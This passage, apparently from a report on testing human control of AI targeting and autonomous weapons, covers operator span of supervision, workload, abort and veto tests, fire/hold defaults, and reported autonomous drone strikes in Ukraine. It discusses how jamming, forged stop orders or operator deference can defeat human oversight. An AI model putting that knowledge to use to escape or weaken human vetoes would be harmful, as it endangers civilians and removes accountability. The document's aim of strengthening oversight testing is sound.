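### Span of supervision

The number of systems that one person can supervise is called the span of supervision. Robotics researchers estimate it with a formula for "fan-out", which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits to Olsen and Goodrich. The formula uses neglect time, which is how long a system can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to deal with that system.

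fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, fan-out is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5. While the operator attends to one drone, the other four fly alone, and each of the five gets attention once every 150 seconds.

This formula assumes that the drones are alike and independent, and that the operator attends to each one as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell drop the last assumption by adding waiting time to interaction time. If each drone waits 30 seconds on average for attention, fan-out falls to 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 3.

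Even the revised figure is an upper limit. An operator with five drones in the original example would be busy 100 per cent of the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance deteriorated significantly when operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Four drones would take 80 per cent of the operator's time and three would take 60 per cent, so three is a more sensible number even without any waiting. The operator in the queue example was already above 70 per cent at 30 recommendations an hour.

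The result also depends on what counts as unacceptable. A surveillance drone neglected for two minutes may miss some footage, while an armed drone may attack the wrong vehicle in that time. For supervision, neglect time should reflect how quickly an error could become irreversible.

### Experiments with several drones

In the four-drone experiment, including waiting time in the calculation lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent under high workload. The drop was 36 per cent even for the version with the 30-second veto, in which the software did the arming and firing. The operators who struggled most used a version that warned them of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. They became so absorbed in fixing the schedule that they missed problems with the drones, and queues built up. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the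 result suggests that software meant to reduce workload can distract operators.

Other estimates vary widely with the task. In early simulations by Olsen and Wood, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight per person, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not.

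In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six experienced pilots supervise simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots wore mixed-reality headsets that showed the fleet above a miniature city. The researchers measured awareness with SAGAT, which pauses the scenario to ask questions, and workload on a ten-point scale. The totals in the last row are calculated from the paper's averages per drone.

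| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered in total | About 198 | About 382 | About 482 |

A test that measured only output would favour 15 drones, even though the pilots' awareness scores had already fallen by more than a quarter at 10. The largest fleet may also have been running out of work, because there were only 532 points to inspect. One pilot said that "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it". With larger fleets, pilots tended to stop improving the plan and respond to alerts instead. This can work when a drone loses its GPS signal and raises an alarm, but a pilot who relies on alerts could miss a mislabelled lorry because it doesn't trigger one.

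Six pilots are too few to establish a limit, and a much larger field experiment seems to contradict their results. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied exercises that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran at US Army urban training sites. One team's system was meant to let a single operator deploy and monitor up to 250 air and ground vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). In the final exercise, one person commanded more than 100 vehicles. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying that the commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they still completed their missions.

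They managed this by directing groups. Oregon State University compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it. If one 30-second command moves ten drones, it takes 3 seconds per drone, and fan-out in the earlier example rises from 5 to 41. Group commands work for telling drones where to go, but not for checking what they find. If those ten drones identify ten different vehicles as launchers, somebody has to examine ten images. To find out whether one person can supervise a swarm, an armed force should therefore count the decisions the swarm needs per hour, as well as its drones.

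### Measuring workload

The standard workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), asks people to rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their own effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. It is familiar and easy to administer, but people usually answer it after the task, so a single score can fail to show five minutes of very high workload in an otherwise easy hour. The swarm commanders in the DARPA exercises instead reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes.

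More frequent ratings can also show the effect of a sudden change in load. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. When swarm size changed only slightly between clips, they tended to rate the same number of drones as more demanding after a larger swarm than after a smaller one. This pattern faded when the size changed by eight or more drones, and accuracy fell after increases that large. The effects were modest and the task was far simpler than targeting, but a test that keeps the load constant could miss the moment when a crew is most likely to fail.

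Testers can also give operators a secondary task and see how well they do it. A person who can answer extra questions while supervising has some capacity to spare. *Plan or not* used puzzles, and the robot's ability to plan significantly affected participants' accuracy on the puzzles and the time they spent on them. In a headquarters, messages from a simulated superior would be more natural, and the four-drone experiment used these. But the extra task takes attention that operators might have used to catch an error, so testers should also run some sessions without it.

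Testers can record physiological signals such as brain activity, heart-rate variability and pupil size continuously without interrupting the operator. But these signals are ambiguous, because heat and movement also affect the heart, and light affects the pupils. They are most useful for finding which minutes of the decision log to examine more closely.

None of these measures shows whether supervision is working. Operator B, who rejected recommendations at random without examining them, would have a very low workload. If workload falls after a software update and the catch rate holds, the update has probably helped. If both fall, the operators may have stopped checking.

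### Quiet watches, fatigue and stress

Too little work is also a problem. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It can affect anyone who monitors an automatic system that rarely needs intervention, such as an air-defence crew on a quiet night.

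This makes the staffing problem harder, because the operator who could meet the five-minute deadline 95 per cent of the time was idle for 90 per cent of the shift. Some load also keeps people engaged. *From One to Many* (2024) found that people who worked with larger groups of active robots had a higher cognitive load but also a stronger sense of flow (absorption in the task). A force may do better to add other useful work to a quiet post, or rotate people through it, than to reduce its workload further.

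Short tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. Suppose an operator reviews five recommendations an hour for eight hours, and one in 50 is wrong. About 45 per cent of shifts will contain no errors, so the operator may go days without seeing one. A half-hour test with five errors is a poor measure of performance in that job. Testers need to observe whole shifts and compare the catch rate in the first hours with the rate in the last, assigning errors to hours at random so that the difficult errors do not all come at the end.

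Testers should assess fatigue separately, because a short break may restore attention but does not replace lost sleep. If a unit expects to work twelve-hour shifts for two weeks, testers should measure its performance near the end of such a period and include a sudden rush of recommendations after a quiet night. They can't reproduce the fear of an incoming missile, but they can add noise, conflicting orders and real time limits. They should treat results from rested volunteers in a quiet room as close to the best a crew will do.

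### Whether faster AI gives people more time to think

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it relieves much of this pressure. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled in March 2026 that staff used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. CSIS quotes him and concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) argues that people can concentrate on the most relevant information when software does in hours what used to take them days.

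Critics expect commanders to use the time AI saves on more targets. Journalist Katrina Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to verify them is eroding (GZERO Media, 2026). Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

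Either side could be right, depending on how many targets commanders add. Suppose that 100 hours of staff work used to produce 100 targets, divided as Cukor describes, and that software makes collecting the data ten times faster:

| | Targets | Hours collecting data | Hours left for analysis | Analysis per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 97 | 3 | 108 seconds |
| With AI, same number of targets | 100 | 9.7 | 90.3 | 54 minutes |
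| With AI, five times as many | 500 | 48.5 | 51.5 | 6 minutes |
| With AI, ten times as many | 1,000 | 97 | 3 | 11 seconds |

Each target gets more analysis than before up to about 790 targets, and less beyond that. At ten times the old number, analysts have a tenth of the time they once had for each. Cukor was making a point in an interview, so the break-even point in a real headquarters could be very different. Commanders also don't always use the software's full capacity. US strikes in Iran settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor, although the supply of aircraft and munitions may explain that better than restraint.

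An armed force can also use the time saved to employ fewer people. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target.

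At 90 seconds each, 1,000 decisions an hour would require 25 people working without a pause, or 36 who were busy 70 per cent of the time. A cell of 20 that did nothing else would have 72 seconds per decision, and a single commander who approved them all would have 3.6 seconds. The Army did not say that a cell of 20 should reach this rate, and software could settle many easy cases. But Probasco's comparison measures efficiency and gives no figures for how many errors either cell caught, so it cannot show that 20 people supervise as well as 2,000 did.

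The same calculation can make high numbers look manageable. Maven's reported 5,000 targets a day is about 208 an hour, which eight people on duty could review at 90 seconds each. If a proper check takes half an hour of an analyst's time, the force would need about 150 people on duty. The published figures for Maven do not include how long a proper check takes or how many people do the checking, so we cannot tell from them whether 5,000 a day is too many.

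Richard and colleagues describe a planning system in which the number of items each officer monitors depends on how fast the software produces them, regardless of how many the staff can handle. Officers in this system have the least time to intervene when the tempo is highest. A force could instead have the software release a new proposal only when a reviewer is free. It would then miss some fleeting targets, which a commander might accept for planned strikes but not for rocket launchers about to fire.

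Testers could also find out how commanders use the time that software saves. They could give comparable crews the same software and pool of possible targets, then ask half the crews for a fixed number of targets and the other half for as many as they can justify. If the second group spends less time on each target and catches fewer of the seeded errors, part of its extra speed came from supervising less.

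## Acting: testing the power to refuse, change or stop an attack

A crew can recognise the mislabelled lorry with a minute to spare and still destroy it, because the cancel command is buried in a menu, the radio link is down or the missile no longer accepts orders. The fourth claim in the launcher's assurance case was that a decision to cancel takes effect, and the example threshold was that this should happen for 99 per cent of timely orders. Testers can check much of this claim without waiting for the AI to make a mistake, because a stop order has to work whatever the reason for it.

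### What a veto needs

To veto an attack, an operator needs the authority to do so, a working control, a live link to the weapon, a weapon that responds, and enough time. If each of these five is present in 98 per cent of attacks and they fail independently, all five are present in only about 90 per cent. To reach 99 per cent overall, each would have to be present about 99.8 per cent of the time. In practice, failures often coincide. Jamming, for example, can cut the link and fill the crew's screen with warnings at the same time. Such overlap makes the overall figure somewhat better than 90 per cent, but it concentrates the failures in the heaviest fighting.

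Crew members may disagree about who can cancel a strike that the commander has already approved, so testers can start by asking each of them separately. If the answers differ, testers have found a problem before the scenario begins. During the scenario, they can make the commander unreachable, have a simulated family enter the blast radius, and see whether the operator cancels the strike or spends the remaining seconds asking for permission.

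The control has to work for the people who will use it, so testers should try it with a crew that has just taken over the shift, with operators wearing gloves, and with a frozen screen. They should not count stops that depend on the test team's own safety equipment. In its autonomy guidebook, DoD recommends emergency stop buttons for test teams and "runtime assurance", a separate layer of software that monitors the system and can force it into a safe state. If the fielded weapon lacks these, using them to stop it on the test range shows only that the engineers could stop it.

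Testers can break the link by jamming, delaying or cutting it. A weapon may also receive an order and not act on it, perhaps because its software is restarting or has entered a final homing phase that ignores messages. Testers should therefore send the stop order in every operating mode and during the changes between modes. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which the Federation of American Scientists excerpted, lists other causes of failure they can test, including human error, malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. Testers also need to check that the weapon rejects forged stop orders, because an enemy could otherwise use them to disarm it.

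The last requirement is enough time to act. Testers can reduce that time by revealing the reason to stop later and later in the attack, until the crew can no longer respond.

DARPA's tests of a dogfighting AI are a good example of a veto that worked. After the program beat a human pilot in simulation, the agency put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot who could disable it, take control and land. According to a researcher quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, many of the novel behaviours that had excited people in simulation gave the pilots reason to shut it off. These pilots were in an unusually strong position to intervene, because stopping the AI was part of their job and they sat in the aircraft, so they didn't depend on a radio link. The tests are therefore weak evidence about whether an operator with a tablet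 a hundred kilometres from the weapon could do the same.

DoD also recommends using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for weak points before a live test. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. For each command, they ask what would happen if nobody gave it, if somebody gave it when they should not, or if it came too early, too late, in the wrong order, or for too long or too short a time. For instance, a cancel message might arrive before the launch message, so that the weapon discards the cancellation and then launches. A weapon might also pause and then resume its attack, or turn away from the lorry and into an occupied field.

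According to DoD, one team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight test. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. Some handovers between the human and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre intended to make a handover safe may have been unsafe.

### Different tests in, on and out of the loop

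For systems with a human in the loop, the interface has to support an informed choice, but that choice can be very limited. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced a successful combat trial of a drone that intercepts Shaheds, the long-range attack drones Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The operator selects a target and clicks once, then the interceptor flies out, recognises the Shahed and homes in on it. Fedorov said the technology automates 95 per cent of the interception, according to InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026).

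That may be enough human involvement for shooting down an uncrewed bomb over a field. A test should still put a friendly drone or a light aircraft among the tracks, to see whether the operator refrains from clicking. In other runs, testers could wait until ten seconds after the click to reveal that the target is friendly, then see whether anyone can call the interceptor back.

With a human operator on the loop, testers have to assess whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the operator, and whether the operator responds effectively. Suppose that the system raises an alert in 80 per cent of the attacks that should be stopped, and that the operator stops 90 per cent of the attacks with an alert in time but only 10 per cent of those without one. Overall, the operator stops 74 per cent of the attacks that should be stopped (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Perfect responses to alerts would raise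 this to 82 per cent, whereas raising the alert rate to 95 per cent instead would raise it to 86 per cent.

In this example, better alerts would help more than a better crew. But a mislabelled target often triggers no alert, so testers should report separate alert rates for mechanical faults and wrong targets. If they report only a combined rate, readers could miss that a system reliably reports a failing engine but never reports a doubtful identification.

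When the human is out of the loop, the test is whether the weapon operates reliably and stays within the commander's intent. A weapon can meet every written limit and still fail. For example, it might attack a real launcher that is inside the permitted area and time but beside a hospital entrance, even though no commander would have approved the attack.

### An abort test

An abort test measures how late a stop order can be and still work. Testers can run one with an inert or simulated missile, provided that the controls, the radio and the operators are the real ones:

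1. Engineers send stop orders later and later in the flight until one fails. This gives the point of no return with a clear link.
2. Operators then run complete missions, and at an unannounced moment a reason to stop appears.
3. Testers record when the reason became visible, when the operator gave the order, when the weapon received it, when it complied, and where it came down.
4. They repeat the test at different moments in the flight, and with a delayed, jammed or lost link.

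For example, suppose a missile flies for 80 seconds and needs 8 seconds to turn away from the village. If an order normally takes 1 second to arrive, the operator's point of no return is 9 seconds before impact. Suppose also that the enemy jams the link so that only one message in four gets through, and the system resends the order every 2 seconds. The table gives the share of stop orders that should work if each message has the same independent chance of arriving.

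| Order given | Clear link | Link takes 5 seconds | One message in four arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds before impact | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| 30 seconds before impact | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 20 seconds before impact | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 10 seconds before impact | 100 per cent | 0 per cent | 25 per cent |

To meet the 99 per cent threshold under this jamming, the operator would have to give the order about 40 seconds before impact. That leaves 40 seconds of the flight to notice the problem and decide, instead of 71.

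The result also depends on how testers define a "timely" order. The jammed weapon fails if any order given at least 9 seconds before impact counts as timely, but it passes if testers move the deadline to 40 seconds before impact, even though the crew has lost nearly half of its time. Testers should therefore report the length of the window along with the success rate. They should also check whether the crew's screen shows the new deadline, since an operator who is still working to the old one may miss the new one while trying to be sure.

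A communication link can fail in only one direction. If the stop order reaches the missile but the confirmation doesn't come back, the operator may waste time resending the order or warn people to evacuate unnecessarily. The more dangerous error is a screen that shows "cancelled" as soon as the order is sent, even if the missile never receives it. Testers can block each direction separately and ask the operator what the missile is doing.

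Orders to change an attack need to be tested the same way. If the operator moves the aim point 50 metres away from a house, testers should measure where the missile lands and check that the missile did not revert to the original aim point when the link dropped.

### What happens when no order arrives

If the link is lost completely, or if the operator has fainted or is busy with another target, the outcome depends on the system's default. A default-to-fire design, such as the 30-second veto in the four-drone experiment, goes ahead with the attack unless somebody objects. A default-to-hold design does nothing until somebody approves.

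There seems to be no published experiment comparing the two with the same crew and targets. The table below uses a hypothetical calculation to show what such an experiment should measure. It assumes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong. The crew reviews 800 in time, and of those it catches 70 per cent of the wrong proposals and rejects 4 per cent of the right ones. In the first case, wrong proposals take as long to review as right ones. In the second, they take longer, so the crew reviews only 10 of the 50 in time.

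| | Default to fire | Default to hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong proposals equally quick to review** | | |
| Wrong targets struck | 22 | 12 |
| Valid targets lost | 30 | 220 |
| **Wrong proposals slower to review** | | |
| Wrong targets struck | 43 | 3 |
| Valid targets lost | 32 | 192 |

Holding fire misses 19 valid targets for each wrong strike it prevents in the first case, but only 4 in the second. The second case is probably more realistic. A test that records only the average review time would make default-to-fire look better than it is.

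Holding fire is still the wrong default for a ship under missile attack. The earlier text of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 let human-supervised autonomous weapons defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against attacks that were too fast or too numerous for operators to handle, as long as the weapons did not select people as targets. For semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, the same text required a partial hold if communications failed. The weapon could not select and attack targets that no authorised operator had already selected, but it could apparently still finish an attack on a target that an operator had selected, even if a bus had since pulled up beside it.

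The choice of default also depends on how an enemy could exploit it. An enemy can stop a default-to-hold weapon's attacks by jamming it. Jamming a default-to-fire weapon prevents the operator from intervening at a time the enemy chooses, which could be when a column of refugees is passing. Tests should therefore include an opposing team that knows the default and tries to exploit it.

"Hold" also has to be defined as a physical action. A program can wait indefinitely, but a drone that loses its link has to circle, return, land or crash, and it will eventually run out of power, possibly over someone's home. Testers should make the link fail at many points along the route and record where the drone ends up. To follow DoD's instruction to test the system when the expected human is absent, they can have the operator leave the chair without warning the rest of the crew.

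### When activation is the last decision

If a weapon selects its own targets after launch and nobody can contact it, the last human decision is to activate it. Whether that decision amounts to judgment over the use of force depends largely on whether the commander can foresee what the weapon will strike.

Testers can measure how well a commander predicts what a weapon will attack. They give the commander the normal briefing, a map of a ten-kilometre box, and the weapon's settings for a twenty-minute search. Before activation, the commander marks everything the weapon might attack and everything it should never attack, and estimates how likely each attack is. Testers then run the weapon's real software through the same scene many times, varying the weather, traffic and enemy movements, and compare the results with the predictions.

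If the weapon attacks 160 objects over 100 runs and the commander marked 144 of them beforehand as possible targets, 10 per cent of the attacks were surprises. Testers need to look at those 16 one by one, because a surprise attack on a school bus is far more serious than one on an enemy fuel truck. A commander could avoid all surprises by marking every object on the map, so testers should also count the marked objects that the weapon never attacked.

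Predictions usually get worse as the search gets longer. Suppose lorries carrying pipes enter the box at random, three an hour on average, and the weapon attacks one in ten of them as a launcher. If the weapon can keep attacking, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 10 per cent in twenty minutes and 45 per cent in two hours. Testers could ask commanders to estimate this chance for searches of different lengths. Commanders who give the same answer for twenty minutes and two hours have not understood what the time limit is for.

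Supporters of such weapons can fairly reply that nobody can recall an artillery shell either. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that some experts go further and argue that AI should become compulsory in weapons, because a weapon that can still make a decision before it strikes is safer than a shell that cannot see what it will hit. This argument is reasonable if the weapon can recognise a reason not to attack. But gunners know roughly where a shell will land, whereas where a searching weapon strikes depends on what is in its search area. Testers could give commanders the same prediction task for both weapons and compare how large and serious their errors are.

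Legal scholars disagree about responsibility when a prediction fails. Some hold that whoever deploys the weapon remains responsible for the result, including for the precautions taken beforehand. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, objects that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, which is hard to show if the weapon chose the target unobserved. He adds that after a jammed mission, no one can verify what the drones saw or targeted. Tests can partly avoid that problem by recording, as DoD recommends, the system's sensor readings, its internal picture of the scene and the steps that led to each decision. Testers can then find out whether an unexpected result came from a misread image, a badly drawn boundary or a setting that the commander misunderstood.

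### Autonomous strikes in Ukraine

Two reported attacks in Ukraine appear to have involved weapons of this kind, and the evidence for them differs.

The first took place near Bakhmut about two years before it became public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions with no connection to an operator and no video, programmed to attack whatever they found. He said people later flew other drones over the area and saw that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck. His statements are the only evidence for these deaths, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, and Small Wars Journal adds the words "if true". Castellanos-Jankiewicz nevertheless treats the deaths as fact.

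Kokhanovskyy was in a position to know, but he also has a stake in how Ukraine regulates autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal reports that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors and wants Ukraine to relax its requirement that a human verify targets in the final stage. Even if his account is accurate, it covers only what the drones hit. Without video or other recordings, nobody can tell what else they attacked and missed, or whether they passed over a wounded soldier by design or by chance.

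The second attack is better documented. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer reports that human operators had programmed it to fly to the station and then choose its own exact target there, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall on the way in and exploded.

The deaths are undisputed, but the claim that the drone was autonomous rests on accounts from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They reported that the drones had cameras but no antennas. They also reported that the onboard computer was unencrypted, so they could read the stored terrain images and the code showing which objects the drone had been trained to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's reporting, adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

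*The New York Times* confirmed part of this account. Its reporters photographed the computers in two other recovered drones, and Nvidia identified the computers as its Jetson Orin, a small commercial model. Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The computer alone would not be proof, because a drone could use one just to follow landmarks. The missing antennas and the target code are much stronger evidence, but no outside body seems to have published an analysis of either. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

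The drone was therefore probably choosing its own final target, though this has not been independently established. But people chose to attack a gas station, and the drone seems to have killed bystanders because it flew into a wall, so the deaths are a poor example of an AI choosing the wrong target. If testers asked commanders only to predict which objects the drone would select, they would miss this danger, so they should also ask where a failed weapon might come down.

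More cases are likely. Ukrainian officials say that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. According to Meduza, Fedorov said that Ukraine is testing AI in Crimea that selects targets independently, with no reported deaths so far. It is unclear how these tests fit with the rule on human verification.

### Why operators may not use the veto

An operator can have all five parts of a working veto and still hesitate to use it. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the AI's speed and authority. He thinks it changes nothing when an operator disagrees with the AI and turns out to be right.

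Operators' incentives support at least part of Hoskins's argument. If an operator cancels a strike on a real launcher and it then fires on a town, everyone will know whose decision it was. If the target was a lorry mistaken for a launcher, nobody may learn that the operator was right to cancel. Approving a strike is easier to defend, since the software recommended it and the commander agreed. But deference is not inevitable, as DARPA's test pilots switched off an AI that had impressed its developers. Hoskins's argument is stronger where operators have to justify a refusal as an exception than where stopping the system is their job.

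Testers can measure how much these pressures matter by randomly dividing comparable crews and giving them the same seeded errors. In one trial, half the crews could see a note that a general has already endorsed each target. In another, half could have to write a report for a superior after every refusal, while the rest give one line of reasons for every decision, whether they approve or refuse. If the share of errors caught falls from 70 to 45 per cent when the general's name appears, the endorsement is causing the drop, and a better interface will not fix it. Showing operators the target before anyone senior comments on it might. Commanders could also have analysts check a sample of refused targets afterwards, so that operators get credit for correct refusals.

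Operators can also be blamed for failures they had little chance to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. An operator whose stop order had a 25 per cent chance of getting through is in this position if the official account says a human was supervising the missile.

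Castellanos-Jankiewicz worries about the opposite outcome, in which nobody answers for the deaths because the operators chose only a category of target and the companies that built the system have no liability. An abort test helps with both problems if testers record which part of the veto was missing each time an attack should have stopped and did not. The designers and whoever accepted the weapon are responsible if the link was jammed or the weapon ignored an order. The commander is responsible if the crew did not know who was allowed to cancel. The operator is fairly to blame only if all five parts were in place and they had enough information to see that the attack was wrong.

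## Designing a test under operational conditions

An abort test can show that a stop order works, but not whether a busy staff would notice that it should give one. To find that out, testers have to give a staff mistakes to catch while it works with its usual people, screens and interruptions. The test described here is for a brigade staff that reviews vehicles an AI has nominated for planned strikes, including the suspected launcher at the edge of the village. Its numbers are examples unless a source is named.

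### The claim and the crews

The claim might read, "When trained brigade operators use version 4.2 of the software to review 30 nominations an hour, they catch at least 90 per cent of its errors and reject at most 10 per cent of its correct nominations." This wording fixes the test conditions and pass marks in advance. Engineers cannot improve the model halfway through, because the result would then apply to neither version, and nobody can quietly slow the queue to 15 nominations an hour. Testers also have to agree on what counts as catching an error. An operator who requests another drone image has caught the error only if the strike is delayed until the image arrives.

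The lawyer and the commander see whatever the operator passes, and they will stop some of the remaining errors. Testers should record these separately from the errors the operator catches, because a staff that depends on its lawyer to find half the mistakes is likely to miss more of them on nights when the lawyer is covering three brigades.

Operational testing requires representative users, but a programme office may prefer volunteers who like the software and have used it for months. If the best third of operators catch 95 per cent of errors and the rest catch 80 per cent, the whole force catches 85 per cent. Testing only the best third would pass a system that would fail if everyone were tested. The testers therefore draw 36 operators by lot, three from each of 12 brigades that are due to receive the software. They keep people who barely passed the course and do not replace anyone who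 struggles on the first day.

### Scenarios, deception and tempo

The Department of Defense (DoD) says in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. Testers can use that sensitivity to choose scenarios. In its autonomy guidebook, DoD recommends an automated search for conditions in which a model's output changes rapidly. If the model's label for a vehicle changes from "lorry" to "launcher" as snow cover rises from 30 to 40 per cent, some scenarios should have 35 per cent snow cover.

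Most of the scenes should still be ordinary, because operators spend most of their time on ordinary scenes and the routine is part of what makes them less attentive. Testers introduce bad data into this routine. For example, a drone feed freezes, a satellite image arrives six hours late, or the map omits a clinic that opened last month. An opposing team with its own commander builds decoys, replays old radio signals and moves a real launcher as soon as the drone has passed. The team may study what fooled the staff and do more of it the next day.

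Tempo and fatigue need to vary together. Suppose testers get these catch rates:

| | 15 nominations an hour | 30 nominations an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rested operators | 92 per cent | 88 per cent |
| Operators at the end of a night shift | 87 per cent | 58 per cent |

The faster queue lowers rested operators' scores by 4 points, and the night shift lowers the scores of operators with the slower queue by 5 points. Together, the two changes lower scores by 34 points, rather than the 9 that testers might expect after trying each change separately. Statisticians call this an interaction, and testers can find one only by trying the combinations.

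Two tempos, two levels of fatigue, three kinds of weather and two qualities of data make 24 combinations, too many for 36 operators to cover properly. Simulation can help testers decide which combinations to test with human operators.

### Starting with simulated operators

Military testers distinguish between live, virtual and constructive tests. Live tests use real people and equipment in the real world. Virtual tests simulate the environment, often with a real person at the controls. Constructive tests use models for everything, including the operators. DoD advises starting mainly with constructive tests and adding virtual and live elements as the system matures.

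Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber of George Washington University have published the most complete constructive study of how to divide work between people and AI, in *INSIGHT* (2026), INCOSE's systems engineering magazine. In their simulation, an uncrewed ground vehicle must cross a minefield along a network of roads. A drone scans the road ahead, and either a human or an AI classifies it as clear or mined. If the road looks mined, the system chooses another. Driving down a road takes 20 minutes, or about 28 on a diagonal, and removing a mine takes an hour.

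The study combined seven ways of classifying roads with three ways of choosing routes, giving 21 arrangements. In the "human approver" arrangement, which most resembles a staff reviewing AI nominations, the AI classifies the road and reports its confidence. The human accepts the answer if the confidence is high enough and otherwise reclassifies the road. Other arrangements divide the roads by terrain, or let one party hand over the cases it is unsure about.

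The "humans" in the simulation are equations whose accuracy ranges from 65 to 85 per cent depending on the terrain, while the AI's ranges from 55 to 85 per cent. The AI is better on sand, but much less consistent among trees and rocks. The simulation represents fatigue by having each decision slightly lower the human's accuracy and also lower the confidence the human requires before accepting the AI's answer. Singh and Szajnfarber ran the simulation 5,000 times for each environment.

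On small maps, the arrangements hit similar numbers of mines. As maps grew and the simulated humans tired, the human approver and the human working alone hit more mines, while the AI working alone remained steady. Changing the terrain produced a different ranking. The human working alone and a human who could pass uncertain cases to the AI both held up well. The human approver was again among the most affected, along with an AI that passed uncertain cases to a human.

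These results are interactions, because the effect of a new environment depends on who does what. Singh and Szajnfarber compared all 210 pairs of arrangements on how much their results changed between a map of mixed terrain and a map of one terrain. When the one terrain was sand, the change in travel time differed meaningfully between the two arrangements in 77 per cent of pairs, and the change in mines hit did so in 70 per cent. For woodland, the figures were 25 and 18 per cent. In their 2025 presentation, they had also found statistically significant effects of the arrangement, the environment and the interaction between them.

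An early version of the simulation shows how misleading a single environment can be. In *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, Singh and Szajnfarber report that, on average, the AI alone crossed the map in 75.6 minutes and hit 0.26 mines. Humans alone took 212 minutes and humans and AI together took 101.8 minutes, and neither hit any mines. The combination looked like an easy choice, and the presentation illustrates it with a human approver.

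These results don't show how real operators behave. The researchers chose how quickly the humans would tire, so the human approver's worse performance on larger maps partly reflects that assumption. They also assumed that a human was always available and never slowed down, and that the human's and the software's confidence exactly matched their accuracy. Real software often reports high confidence when it is wrong, so a real approver may do worse. The only penalty for hitting a mine was lost time, which doesn't adequately represent the harm of a strike on a family.

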